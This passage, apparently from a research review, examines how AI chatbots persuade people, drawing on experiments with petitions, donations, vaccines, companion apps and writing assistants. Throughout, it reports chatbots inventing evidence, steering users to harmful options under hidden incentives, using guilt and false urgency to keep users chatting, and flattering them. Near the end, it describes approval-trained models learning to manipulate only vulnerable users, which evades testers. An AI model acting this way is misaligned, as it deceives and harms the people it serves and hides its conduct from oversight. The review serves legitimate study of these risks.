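Evidence on weak arguments suggests that people don't simply count the arguments they hear. In a later experiment about a comprehensive exam for final-year students, psychologists varied the numbers of weak and strong arguments separately and found that weak ones could make strong ones less persuasive. Similarly, the political chatbots told to cite what other people think made about as many claims as those told to debate, but persuaded people less.

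People's memory of arguments is a poorer guide to how they were persuaded than it seems. *Repeated Messages*, a summary of a 1979 experiment by Cacioppo and Petty, reports that attitude change had almost no correlation with how many arguments people recalled, but was related to the thoughts they had in response. This counts against the idea that persuasion is simply learning a list of facts. But forgotten facts may still have played a part, because people can adjust their opinion as each fact arrives and then forget the fact.

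Moore and colleagues used a program to sort 84 conversations into two groups by how people's ratings changed after each chatbot message. In 44 conversations, belief hardly changed. In the other 40, it changed a lot early on and then partly reversed. If every claim added similar weight, we would expect a steadier rise and no reversal. A large early change in some people looks more like the effect of a claim that mattered to them.

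However, the sorting method divides people into groups even when they vary smoothly, so there may not be two kinds of listener. The chatbot may also have used its best arguments first, which would produce an early jump under any of the explanations.

### How much should ten facts move someone?

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a standard for how far evidence should move a rational person. It is easiest to use with odds:

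odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, which means odds of 1, and who hears several independent facts that each favour it by 1.5 to 1. (All the numbers in this section's examples are invented.)

- After one fact, the odds are 1.5, which is a probability of 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%.
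- After five facts, the odds are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, or 88%.
- After ten facts, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7, or 98%.

Ten fairly weak facts can therefore justify near certainty, and a person who responds strongly to a long list may be reasoning well. The first five facts raise the probability by 38 percentage points and the next five by only 10, so a person who is moved less by later claims may also be reasoning well.

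The diminishing returns in the chatbot experiments are equally consistent with the idea that one claim matters most, so they do not show which explanation is right. If each claim has a 10% chance of convincing a listener, the chance that at least one does is 41% with 5 claims, 72% with 12 and 98% with 37.

The jump to 98% also depends on the facts being independent. Ten figures from one report may provide little more evidence than a single figure, because if the report is wrong, all ten could be wrong. A chatbot can easily present one finding in several ways, and a listener who does not know the sources may count it more than once.

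### When the speaker chooses the facts

A persuader chooses which facts to present. Suppose that each relevant fact has a 60% chance of favouring a claim if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, which again gives a ratio of 1.5. The persuader looks through all the available facts and has time to present ten that favour the claim. If the listener knows this, the strength of the evidence depends on how much easier it would be to find ten such facts if the claim were true than if it were false.

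| Facts the speaker can choose from | Chance of finding ten if the claim is true | Chance of finding ten if it is false | Where a listener at 50% should end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 98% |
| 20 | 87% | 24% | 78% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 82% | 55% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

The listener hears ten equally strong facts in every row. If the speaker had only ten facts to choose from, it is very unlikely that all ten would favour a false claim. If the speaker had fifty, they could almost always find ten that supported the claim, whether or not it was true, so hearing those ten should hardly change the listener's mind.

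A chatbot that has learned from a vast amount of text can probably find many facts for either side of most political questions, and it never runs out if it can invent them. A long list of facts from it is therefore weak evidence for the side it supports. But a long list from a source known to be honest can still be informative if the facts lie mostly on one side, as they do with a well-refuted conspiracy theory.

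The table also treats all facts as equally strong. A fact much stronger than a listener would expect from an advocate should still affect the listener's opinion. Political opinions depend on priorities too, and a chatbot may mention a consequence of a policy that the listener had never thought about. The listener can reasonably take that consequence into account, while allowing for others that the chatbot may have left out.

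Economists have studied how people can protect themselves against selective disclosure. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. To see why, take a salesman who can hide a car's inspection score, from 1 to 10, but cannot lie about it:

1. If the car scored 10, the salesman shows the score.
2. Buyers therefore know that a hidden score is 9 or lower, so the salesman also gains by showing a 9.
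3. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until buyers treat any hidden score as the worst possible.

This protection works because buyers know that a score exists and can trust it once they see it. Someone talking with a chatbot, however, often does not know which studies it has left out and cannot check the ones it mentions before the next message arrives. They can ask for the strongest evidence on the other side, but a chatbot trying to persuade them may not answer honestly.

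Even a listener who knows exactly how a persuader produces evidence can end up doing what the persuader wants. In a well-known example from economics, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who seems at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that, out of every 100 defendants, implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 people is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

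The judge makes no error of reasoning, but the prosecutor obtains twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants. However, the judge's average belief in guilt stays at the original 30%, because it is 50% for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40.

People who reason correctly and accurately understand how a persuader selects evidence will not, on average, move towards false claims. Yet chatbots that argued for mostly false conspiracy theories substantially raised people's belief in them. Those people must have either reasoned badly or misjudged the source. Misjudging it would have been understandable, because they had not been told that the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

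Moore and colleagues offer some evidence that people's reasoning resembles Bayesian updating. They built a simulated listener that treats each part of a message as evidence and adjusts a network of related beliefs. Another AI rated how human the listener's replies and belief changes seemed, from 0 to 100. The simulated listener scored 81, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for a language model simply told to play the listener. But the simulated listener also gave extra weight to particular styles, such as emotional or authoritative wording, so its success doesn't show that people respond only to reasons.

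### Vigilance or misplaced trust?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than commonly supposed. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it and keep track of which sources have been reliable. Researchers call these habits epistemic vigilance. On this view, adding claims to a message makes it more persuasive because it gives people more reasons, and they reject the reasons that seem poor.

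Several results fit this view. People relied less on an AI after feedback showed that it had misled them, and they were harder to mislead when they were confident and correct. A warning about a campaign chatbot's hidden instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect. In the example above, someone who learns that the speaker has a large supply of facts and a fixed conclusion should likewise give the speaker's claims less weight.

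Alternatively, chatbots may exploit a habit of trust that is normally sound. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* quotes a 1975 paper by Miller and colleagues, who wrote that it "may be irrational to scrutinize the plethora of counterattitudinal messages received daily". Trusting a person who can give twenty detailed reasons is usually sensible, because most people would have to study the subject to come up with them. A chatbot can produce twenty reasons for either side in seconds, so the number of reasons it gives is weak evidence that the case is strong.

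Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) reject the idea of separate routes to persuasion. They argue that people use cues and arguments in the same basic way, as evidence for a conclusion, which makes the distinction between a cue and a reason less clear. On this view, "This speaker knows a great deal, so the claim is probably true" is an ordinary inference. It goes wrong when the speaker's knowledge was not gathered impartially or when the speaker is making things up.

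A long list of arguments can also make people suspicious. Catapano and colleagues showed people a social media post with either three or nine arguments for a brand of coffee. The post with nine made its writer seem more expert but also more biased. People who saw it rated the brand slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it. In another experiment, ten positive restaurant reviews by the same person worked no better than one.

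Catapano suggests that suspicion begins when someone gives more arguments than is normal. In the third experiment, 84% of participants expected a person to review a restaurant only once, and a second review made the reviewer seem more biased. People may expect a chatbot to write at length, so its long lists of claims may not provoke the same suspicion. This could help explain why extra claims did little for the reviewers but seemed to help chatbots. However, the experiments did not compare the two directly, and people can learn more from a policy discussion than from repeated praise for a restaurant.

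Evidence on persistence slightly favours the view that people weigh what they hear. Opinions based on cues should fade sooner than those based on weighing what was said. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore thought that AI's effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, whose shorter, slower messages may have given people more chance to think of objections. Instead, AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over five to ten months, though so little of either effect remained that the shares are very uncertain. Misplaced trust could also have lasting effects, since people have no reason to reconsider a false claim until someone corrects it.

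The evidence on people's sensitivity to truth better supports the explanation based on trust. Vigilance did not filter out false claims in the political conversations, and it seems to work mainly when people already know something relevant or receive feedback. Without either, they have to judge the source, and a fluent chatbot that makes many specific claims gives a good impression whether or not the claims are true.

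Slowing the AI down removed its lead over trained debaters. This result fits both the evidence view and the exploitation view, because the slower AI made fewer claims, which gave people fewer reasons to weigh and also made it seem less expert.

The evidence suggests that people weigh the content of claims but often rely on trust to judge whether the claims are true and fairly chosen. A listener can reasonably do both. But a persuader who floods the conversation with selected or invented facts because he knows the listener cannot check them is still exploiting that trust.

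### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations more directly by writing the claims in advance and having the chatbot use only those. Before the conversation, participants would rate how much various considerations mattered to them, such as cost, fairness and safety. A computer would then randomly assign them to hear one of five sets of claims:

- five strong, true claims chosen at random
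- five strong, true claims that match the person's priorities
- twenty strong, true claims
- five strong claims plus fifteen true but weak ones
- five strong claims, reworded and repeated so that they look like twenty

All the chatbots would write messages of the same total length, adding neutral background where needed, so that length could not explain the results. Half of each group would have several minutes to search the web between messages. The researchers would measure opinions after every message and again a month later, along with what people remembered.

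If each claim adds weight, twenty strong claims should persuade more than five, and repeating the same five should add little. If persuasion depends on finding the right claim for each person, five claims matched to that person should do nearly as well as the twenty. If people respond to the number of claims, weak and repeated claims should also help, but their advantage should shrink when people have time to examine them.

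A second random assignment would test whether people take into account that the chatbot selects claims favoring one side. Half of the participants would learn, truthfully, that a coin toss had decided which side the chatbot argued for and that it had an equally long list for the other side. A rational listener would then give almost no weight to the length of the list, but would still consider any new facts in it. If the repeated claims still persuaded people more than the original five, new reasons could not explain the difference.

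## Does what changes opinions also change behaviour?

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion end by asking people to rate their opinions on a scale. A rating commits them to nothing, and people often fail to act on opinions they sincerely hold. Campaigns and charities usually need people to vote, sign or donate, so researchers have begun to measure actions directly. Their results complicate the view that chatbots persuade through evidence, because chatbots that leave people feeling better informed change more opinions but do not seem to produce more action.

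### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions, six of which appeared in both. One called for seats in Parliament to match how people vote, and another for an end to the ban on work for asylum seekers. As in the 2025 political experiments, participants gave their opinions before and after talking with an AI, and a control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. The researchers instructed the persuasive AI to get people to sign without revealing this aim. After the second set of ratings, a pop-up window let everyone sign the petition by entering their name and email address, which went to the petition's website.

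The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These points count people, unlike the points in an opinion effect, so the second figure means that about one person in five signed who would not have otherwise. The second experiment used some newer models, two new petitions and instructions designed to prompt action, any of which could explain its larger effect.

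Effects on attitudes barely predicted effects on signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and the researchers found no evidence of a real relationship in either. Versions of the chatbot that left people feeling they had learned more also changed attitudes more, as in the 2025 political experiments, but they did not produce more signatures.

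Imprecise estimates can hide a real correlation, and a yes-or-no outcome such as signing is harder to estimate precisely than an average rating. The failure to find a correlation between learning and signing is therefore weaker evidence than the correlation found between learning and attitudes. Still, if facts affected both outcomes equally, experiments this large should have shown some sign of it.

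### Eight ways to get a signature

The second experiment randomly assigned about 1,000 people to each of eight strategies, most of them based on research into why people act.

| Strategy | What the instructions asked the AI to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images of an injustice |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how they will act |
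| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Issue information | Give new facts and expert findings about the problem |
| Impact information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves |
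| All combined | Choose freely among the other strategies, or use none of them |

Of the eight strategies, issue information had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 percentage points, even though it is the closest to the approach that had worked best on opinions. The combined strategy had the largest effect, at 23.7 points.

The researchers also report that combining all eight strategies worked better than the strategy that changed attitudes most. The second experiment included no other persuasive version of the chatbot, so this comparison must rely on people who took part at another time. Differences in models and petitions could explain some of the gap.

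### Why this is not proof of exploitation

The strategies differed too little to show that facts change minds while psychological pressure produces action. With 1,000 people per strategy, the share who signed has a standard error of up to about 1.6 points. By a rough calculation, eight equally good strategies would typically show a gap of about 4 points between best and worst by chance. The actual gap, between the combined strategy and issue information, was 7.5 points, so the combined strategy probably was better, but the order of the strategies in between could easily be due to chance. Issue information, which used no special psychological technique, still had about two-thirds of the largest effect.

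Several of the other strategies are not tricks either. A planning prompt helps people who already want to sign a petition act on that wish, for example by deciding to sign straight after the conversation. Outrage can be a fitting response to a real injustice. Commitment escalation is closer to exploitation, because a person who has agreed to several small statements may sign to seem consistent, regardless of whether the petition is a good one. Yet its effect fell within the same narrow range as the others.

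The eight strategies may have had similar results because, in each case, an AI discussed a cause for several minutes and encouraged the person to sign. People in the control group saw the pop-up after a chat about something else, so much of the effect could come simply from being asked. Testing this would require another group whose chatbot mentioned the petition and asked for a signature without giving facts or using any other strategy.

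### Persuading and mobilizing

Persuasion in the narrow sense means changing the mind of someone who is not yet convinced, while mobilization means getting someone who already agrees to act. In the petition conversations, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not strongly supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. The researchers checked whether this split arose because strong supporters started near the top of the attitude scale and had little room to rise, and concluded that it did not.

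An invented example shows how the effect on opinions can differ from the effect on behaviour. Suppose 100 people see a petition. Half are supporters with an average rating of 90 out of 100, and half are sceptics with an average of 30.

- One chatbot raises the sceptics' average to 50, which is still too low for any of them to sign. Average opinion across the whole audience rises by 10 points, and signing does not change.
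- Another chatbot changes nobody's opinion but gets 20 of the supporters to sign. Signing rises by 20 percentage points.

A researcher who measured only opinions would conclude that the second chatbot had failed. Extra facts might add few signatures because supporters already accept the case and may only need an occasion to act on it. If the chatbot mainly led people to do something they already favoured, its success is poor evidence that it corrupted their judgement. Mobilization can still be manipulative, for example if a chatbot uses guilt to make a supporter donate more than they can afford.

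Political scientists have found a similar division in election campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate was that campaign mail, phone calls and canvassing have no effect on which candidate people choose in US general elections. Close to election day, most voters have already heard the arguments they care about and know which party they prefer. Contact many months earlier sometimes changed preferences, but the effect usually faded before the vote. Campaign contact was more effective in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party.

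Campaigns can, however, influence whether people vote. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassing by the organization that worked with Kalla and Broockman raised turnout by nearly two percentage points, according to Pacific Standard's *Political Campaigns Persuade Few—If Any—Voters*. A chatbot that mobilized one side's supporters could therefore affect a close election without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. But signing a petition in a pop-up window takes far less effort than voting, so the effects on signing are a poor guide to how much a chatbot would raise turnout.

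### A chatbot for parents

In a Chinese trial on vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes almost all cervical cancer, a chatbot also prompted a more consequential action without a detectable change in attitude. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, studied 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. They randomly assigned half of 180 school classes to a group whose parents could use a GPT-4 chatbot for two weeks, and the other half to usual care. The chatbot drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked.

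| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated or booked for vaccination | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Parent willing to vaccinate (before → after) | 74.3% → 70.9% | 72.1% → 68.1% |
| Parent highly confident in the vaccine (before → after) | 61.4% → 66.5% | 57.8% → 60.3% |

The chatbot had no detectable effect on willingness or confidence, although parents' scores on a ten-question test about HPV rose by 0.7 points more than scores in the usual-care group. About three-quarters of parents were willing from the start, so most did not need persuading, but they had to pay for the vaccine, and the version they preferred was in short supply. Nearly nine in ten users asked about safety and side effects, and about seven in ten asked about the right age and eligibility. Many also asked about cost,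 booking and availability.

Information therefore seems able to prompt action when it settles a remaining doubt or tells willing people what to do next. The trial does not show that the information was responsible, because parents in the chatbot group were also sent a link to the chatbot every four days, and these reminders alone may have kept them thinking about the vaccine. Most of the increase was also in bookings, which parents reported themselves. The researchers confirmed vaccinations from official records, but there were only 17 in the chatbot group and one in the other.

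### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment comparing AI with expert humans tested the effect of facts about what a person's action achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with one of these canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, or had a non-political conversation with an AI as a control. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

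Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about how individual donations lead to real results, which is the impact information strategy from the petition study. Such facts differ from facts about the problem. Someone who already believes that children need help may still doubt that 50 pence would make any difference, and a fact about what 50 pence buys addresses that doubt.

People who talked with Claude gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 pence. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Even if each of those extra donors had given the full pound, they would account for only about 6 pence of the difference, so most of it must have come from larger gifts.

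The experiment shows that an AI told to rely on facts can raise real money, but it doesn't show that the facts were the reason. Claude had only one set of instructions, so it couldn't be compared with a version that left out impact facts. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms behind the petition strategies. The largest gaps were for helping them plan (15.0 points on a 100-point scale) and leading them towards a commitment (12.6), compared with 10.3 for impact information. Claude may have used these other techniques without being told to, or people who had just decided to give may have rated the whole conversation more highly.

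AI's advantage was much smaller in messages the length of a social media post. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six posts of up to 280 characters for cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by human writers. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or share it among the charities. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more money in both experiments. A short post can't include many facts or answer someone's doubts, which may be why the gap was much wider in a ten-minute conversation. But the two studies are hard to compare, because the human writers in this one were behavioural science students and laypeople rather than fundraisers, and the sums were tiny.

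Evidence may matter more when people decide where to give than when they decide whether to give. In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations* (White, Allen and colleagues, 2025), about 1,950 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which evaluators rate as one of the most effective charities. Compared with the control group, a conversation with an AI that argued for the foundation raised donations to it by 46.6%, and a written message raised them by 28.7%. A later account, *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, gives 45.9% for the conversation and attributes the gains to evidence-based persuasion.

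These participants had to give the dollar to one charity or the other, so the AI did not need to overcome reluctance to part with money. It had to change their view of which charity was better, which is much like changing an opinion on a policy. The conversation also shifted their moral attitudes about giving. The result is consistent with the idea that facts persuade people when an action depends on a judgement they have not yet made, but the experiment did not include a version of the AI that argued without evidence.

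About four and a half months after the Save the Children conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither Claude's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable by then, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). Fading matters less for a one-off action than for an opinion, because a donation or signature still counts after the person's enthusiasm has gone, whereas an opinion has to last until election day to affect a vote.

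## Have manipulative tactics been shown to work?

Emotional and commitment strategies helped chatbots collect petition signatures, but so did plain information, and several of those strategies were hardly manipulative. Other researchers have tested tactics that fit the definition of exploitation more closely, such as guilt, flattery and hidden aims. As with the tests that removed facts, the best evidence comes from comparing the same chatbot with and without the tactic.

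### Hidden aims, with and without tactics

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive product or a habit of self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three AI agents. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden incentive to steer the person towards a harmful option. The third had the same incentive plus a set of established psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

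| Agent | Switched to a harmful option, financial | Switched to a harmful option, emotional |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden incentive | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden incentive plus tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures.)

The hidden incentive made a large difference, and adding the tactics made no further difference. The gap between the neutral agent and the others is weak evidence about manipulation, because the agents recommended different options. An agent that gave ordinary, plausible reasons for a bad product might have done equally well.

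The second and third agents differed only in the tactics, but each group made about 115 decisions of each type, so by a rough calculation the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly 20 percentage points or more. The second agent was also free to manipulate people in its own way. The tactics seem to have made the influence easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent with tactics, compared with 13% for the agent with only the incentive.

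Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave two versions of Gemini 3 Pro the same hidden goal of arguing for one side of a policy, one of two invented investment funds, or one of two invented health supplements. They told one version to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. They told the other only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's.

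The table shows the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. The first figure in each cell is for the version told to use manipulative cues, and the second is for the version given only the goal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further towards the side they already favoured | 56% / 55% | 49% / 42%* | 59% / 50%* |
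| Switched to the chatbot's side | 49% / 46% | 65% / 62% | 55% / 41%* |
| Agreed to sign a petition or consult an adviser | 40% / 39% | 20% / 19% | 21% / 21% |
| Committed some of their bonus money | 15% / 15% | 62% / 60% | 11% / 10% |

The cues may have helped slightly, since results were not clearly worse with them in any of the twelve comparisons. But only three differences were significant, and none involved an action. On public policy, the subject closest to the large political experiments, the cues added at most about 3 points.

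The instructions to manipulate may have produced larger gains in health by making the conversation livelier, rather than through the manipulative cues themselves. Participants rated the version given only the goal 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge and 2.7 for helpfulness, compared with 3.3 and 3.2 for the version told to use cues. The version given only the goal also strengthened people's views less often than a set of one-sided information cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety restrictions on health topics made the model less engaging.

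Chatbots were less persuasive when they appealed to fear or guilt, and more persuasive when they maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources. But a chatbot may turn to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone, so the guilt may not be what caused the failure.

### Neutral and exaggerated explanations

Exaggerated wording gave no advantage over neutral wording when people made decisions with an AI's help. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from a short profile whether a student would pass a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The extremely persuasive explanations used exaggerated and manipulative wording.

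People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase was slightly smaller with the persuasive explanations, and it tapered off with the extreme ones, which also slowed people down. Average accuracy was about the same in every group. In an exploratory analysis, the explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often.

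This result fits the idea that people respond to what looks like evidence. They were more willing to accept a wrong prediction when it came with a calm explanation, and stronger language did not increase their willingness further.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Manipulative tactics have worked most clearly in AI companions, chatbots that apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer for friendship, romance or emotional support. The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most of them benefit when people stay longer. An app can tell that someone is about to leave when the person says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users did this in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations.

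The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short chats on six popular apps and end each chat with a goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, the wellness companion Flourish, never used one, so companion chatbots can avoid these tactics.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk with the same GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. A computer randomly chose the companion's reply. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

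| Reply to the goodbye | What the chatbot wrote | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Wished the person a calm and peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | Mentioned one more thing it wanted to tell them | 98 | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Described grabbing the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | Complained that it had not had an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
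| Leaving too soon | Objected that they were only getting to know each other | 43 | 1.0 |
| Neglect | Pleaded that it existed only for the person | 42 | 0.9 |

Every tactic kept people talking significantly longer than the neutral reply, although even the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the others gave people something to answer. A friendly question might have kept them talking too, but the experiment did not include one.

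Still, the reasons people stayed look more like exploitation than persuasion. Curiosity explained much of the effect after the fear-of-missing-out reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. In 75%, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely, perhaps to avoid offending the program.

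In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint reply and 70 after the neglect reply. It was 43 after the fear-of-missing-out reply, even though people found that reply more manipulative than the neutral one. The tactic that kept people longest therefore seems to carry little risk of driving users away.

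### Agreement, flattery and warmth

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and favour arguments for what they already think. A sycophantic chatbot could mislead people by exploiting their wish to be right, even without a goal of its own.

The broadest test is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included sharing money with a stranger, investing and estimating a tax bill. They first reported which way they were leaning. Then, before deciding, they had either no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

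The researchers measured how far apart people with opposite leanings ended up:

- **No chat:** The two sides were about 1.03 standard deviations apart.
- **Ordinary chatbot:** The gap was 0.22 smaller, although 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the person's leaning.
- **More sycophantic chatbot:** With 77% supporting considerations, the gap was only 0.03 smaller than with no chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

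Extra sycophancy therefore mostly cancelled the moderating effect of ordinary advice, but did not push people to extremes. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had wrongly expected the ordinary chatbot to drive the two sides further apart.

Flattery was the weakest predictor of people's decisions among the three parts of sycophancy, and the share of supporting arguments was the strongest. This suggests that a sycophantic chatbot influences people mainly by selecting what they hear. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some bias towards their own side and allow for it, so they are misled only when the bias is stronger than they are used to. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than others did.

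Studies of a single topic have found more harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair it than those who used a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of people's mistaken beliefs during problem-solving tasks. Both studies compared high sycophancy with low, so they do not show whether people would have done better without AI.

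Praise and a friendly tone have not been shown to persuade people on their own. Flattery was associated with success in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but they had not assigned it at random. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) randomly assigned it as part of a warm tone. Their 407 British participants read experts' advice on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, then talked with an AI that argued against the experts. The AI gave everyone the same arguments, but added greetings, praise and emojis for some participants. It also related the arguments to some participants' work or hobbies.

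The plain version, with neither warmth nor personal references, was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone reduced the AI's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but adding both left it about as persuasive as the plain version. These additions had no detectable effect on decisions. In every group, more than half of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

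Emojis are a crude form of warmth, and the researchers suggest they may have made the AI seem less competent. Warmth could also mislead people indirectly. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others in which training models to use warm language made them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Suggestions that shape what people write

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them, by suggesting ways to continue a sentence that they can accept or ignore. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

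Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues confirmed the effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and quotes Naaman calling the influence "the subtlest of manipulations".

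Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted opinions more than pre-written arguments did, so reading one-sided arguments cannot explain the whole effect. The researchers attribute the larger shift to people writing part of the biased view themselves, and psychologists have found that expressing a view can change what a person believes.

Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Warning people about a campaign chatbot's hidden instructions had roughly halved its effect, perhaps because people can discount a speaker's arguments more easily than sentences they have just written as their own.

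In *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers still used their judgement and accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. It influenced them much as a newspaper influences readers by deciding which issues to cover. This influence works partly by selecting the reasons people see, as a sycophantic chatbot does, and only partly by bypassing their reasoning.

### How training on approval can teach manipulation

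A chatbot can become manipulative without anyone instructing it to. Developers train models partly on which replies people prefer, and this makes those kinds of reply more common. De Freitas and colleagues attribute sycophancy to this training. People's approval can be a poor guide, however. In the study of personal conflicts, participants rated the sycophantic AI's replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, although it had made them less willing to repair the conflict.

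Training on approval can also teach a model to treat susceptible people differently. Suppose that 5% of users are susceptible to manipulation. (These numbers are invented.) Everyone approves of honest replies 80% of the time. Susceptible users approve of manipulative replies 95% of the time, but other users do so only 50% of the time. The average approval depends on whom the model manipulates:

- Nobody: 80%
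- Everybody: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 95% ≈ 52%
- Only susceptible users: 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 95% ≈ 81%

If the model can tell from the conversation who is susceptible, training will favour the third policy. Marcus Williams and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with models trained on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the vulnerable users while behaving normally with the rest. Such behaviour is hard to detect. In the invented example, a tester reading conversations at random would find manipulation in only one in twenty.

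Later evidence suggests that more flattery does not always increase users' approval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All favoured the user's side, but models had not become more sycophantic since 2024. Companies may already have settled near the level of sycophancy that most users like. However, these results are averages over standard messages, so they would not reveal whether a model behaved differently with a few susceptible people.

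### Companionship, private choices and policy debates

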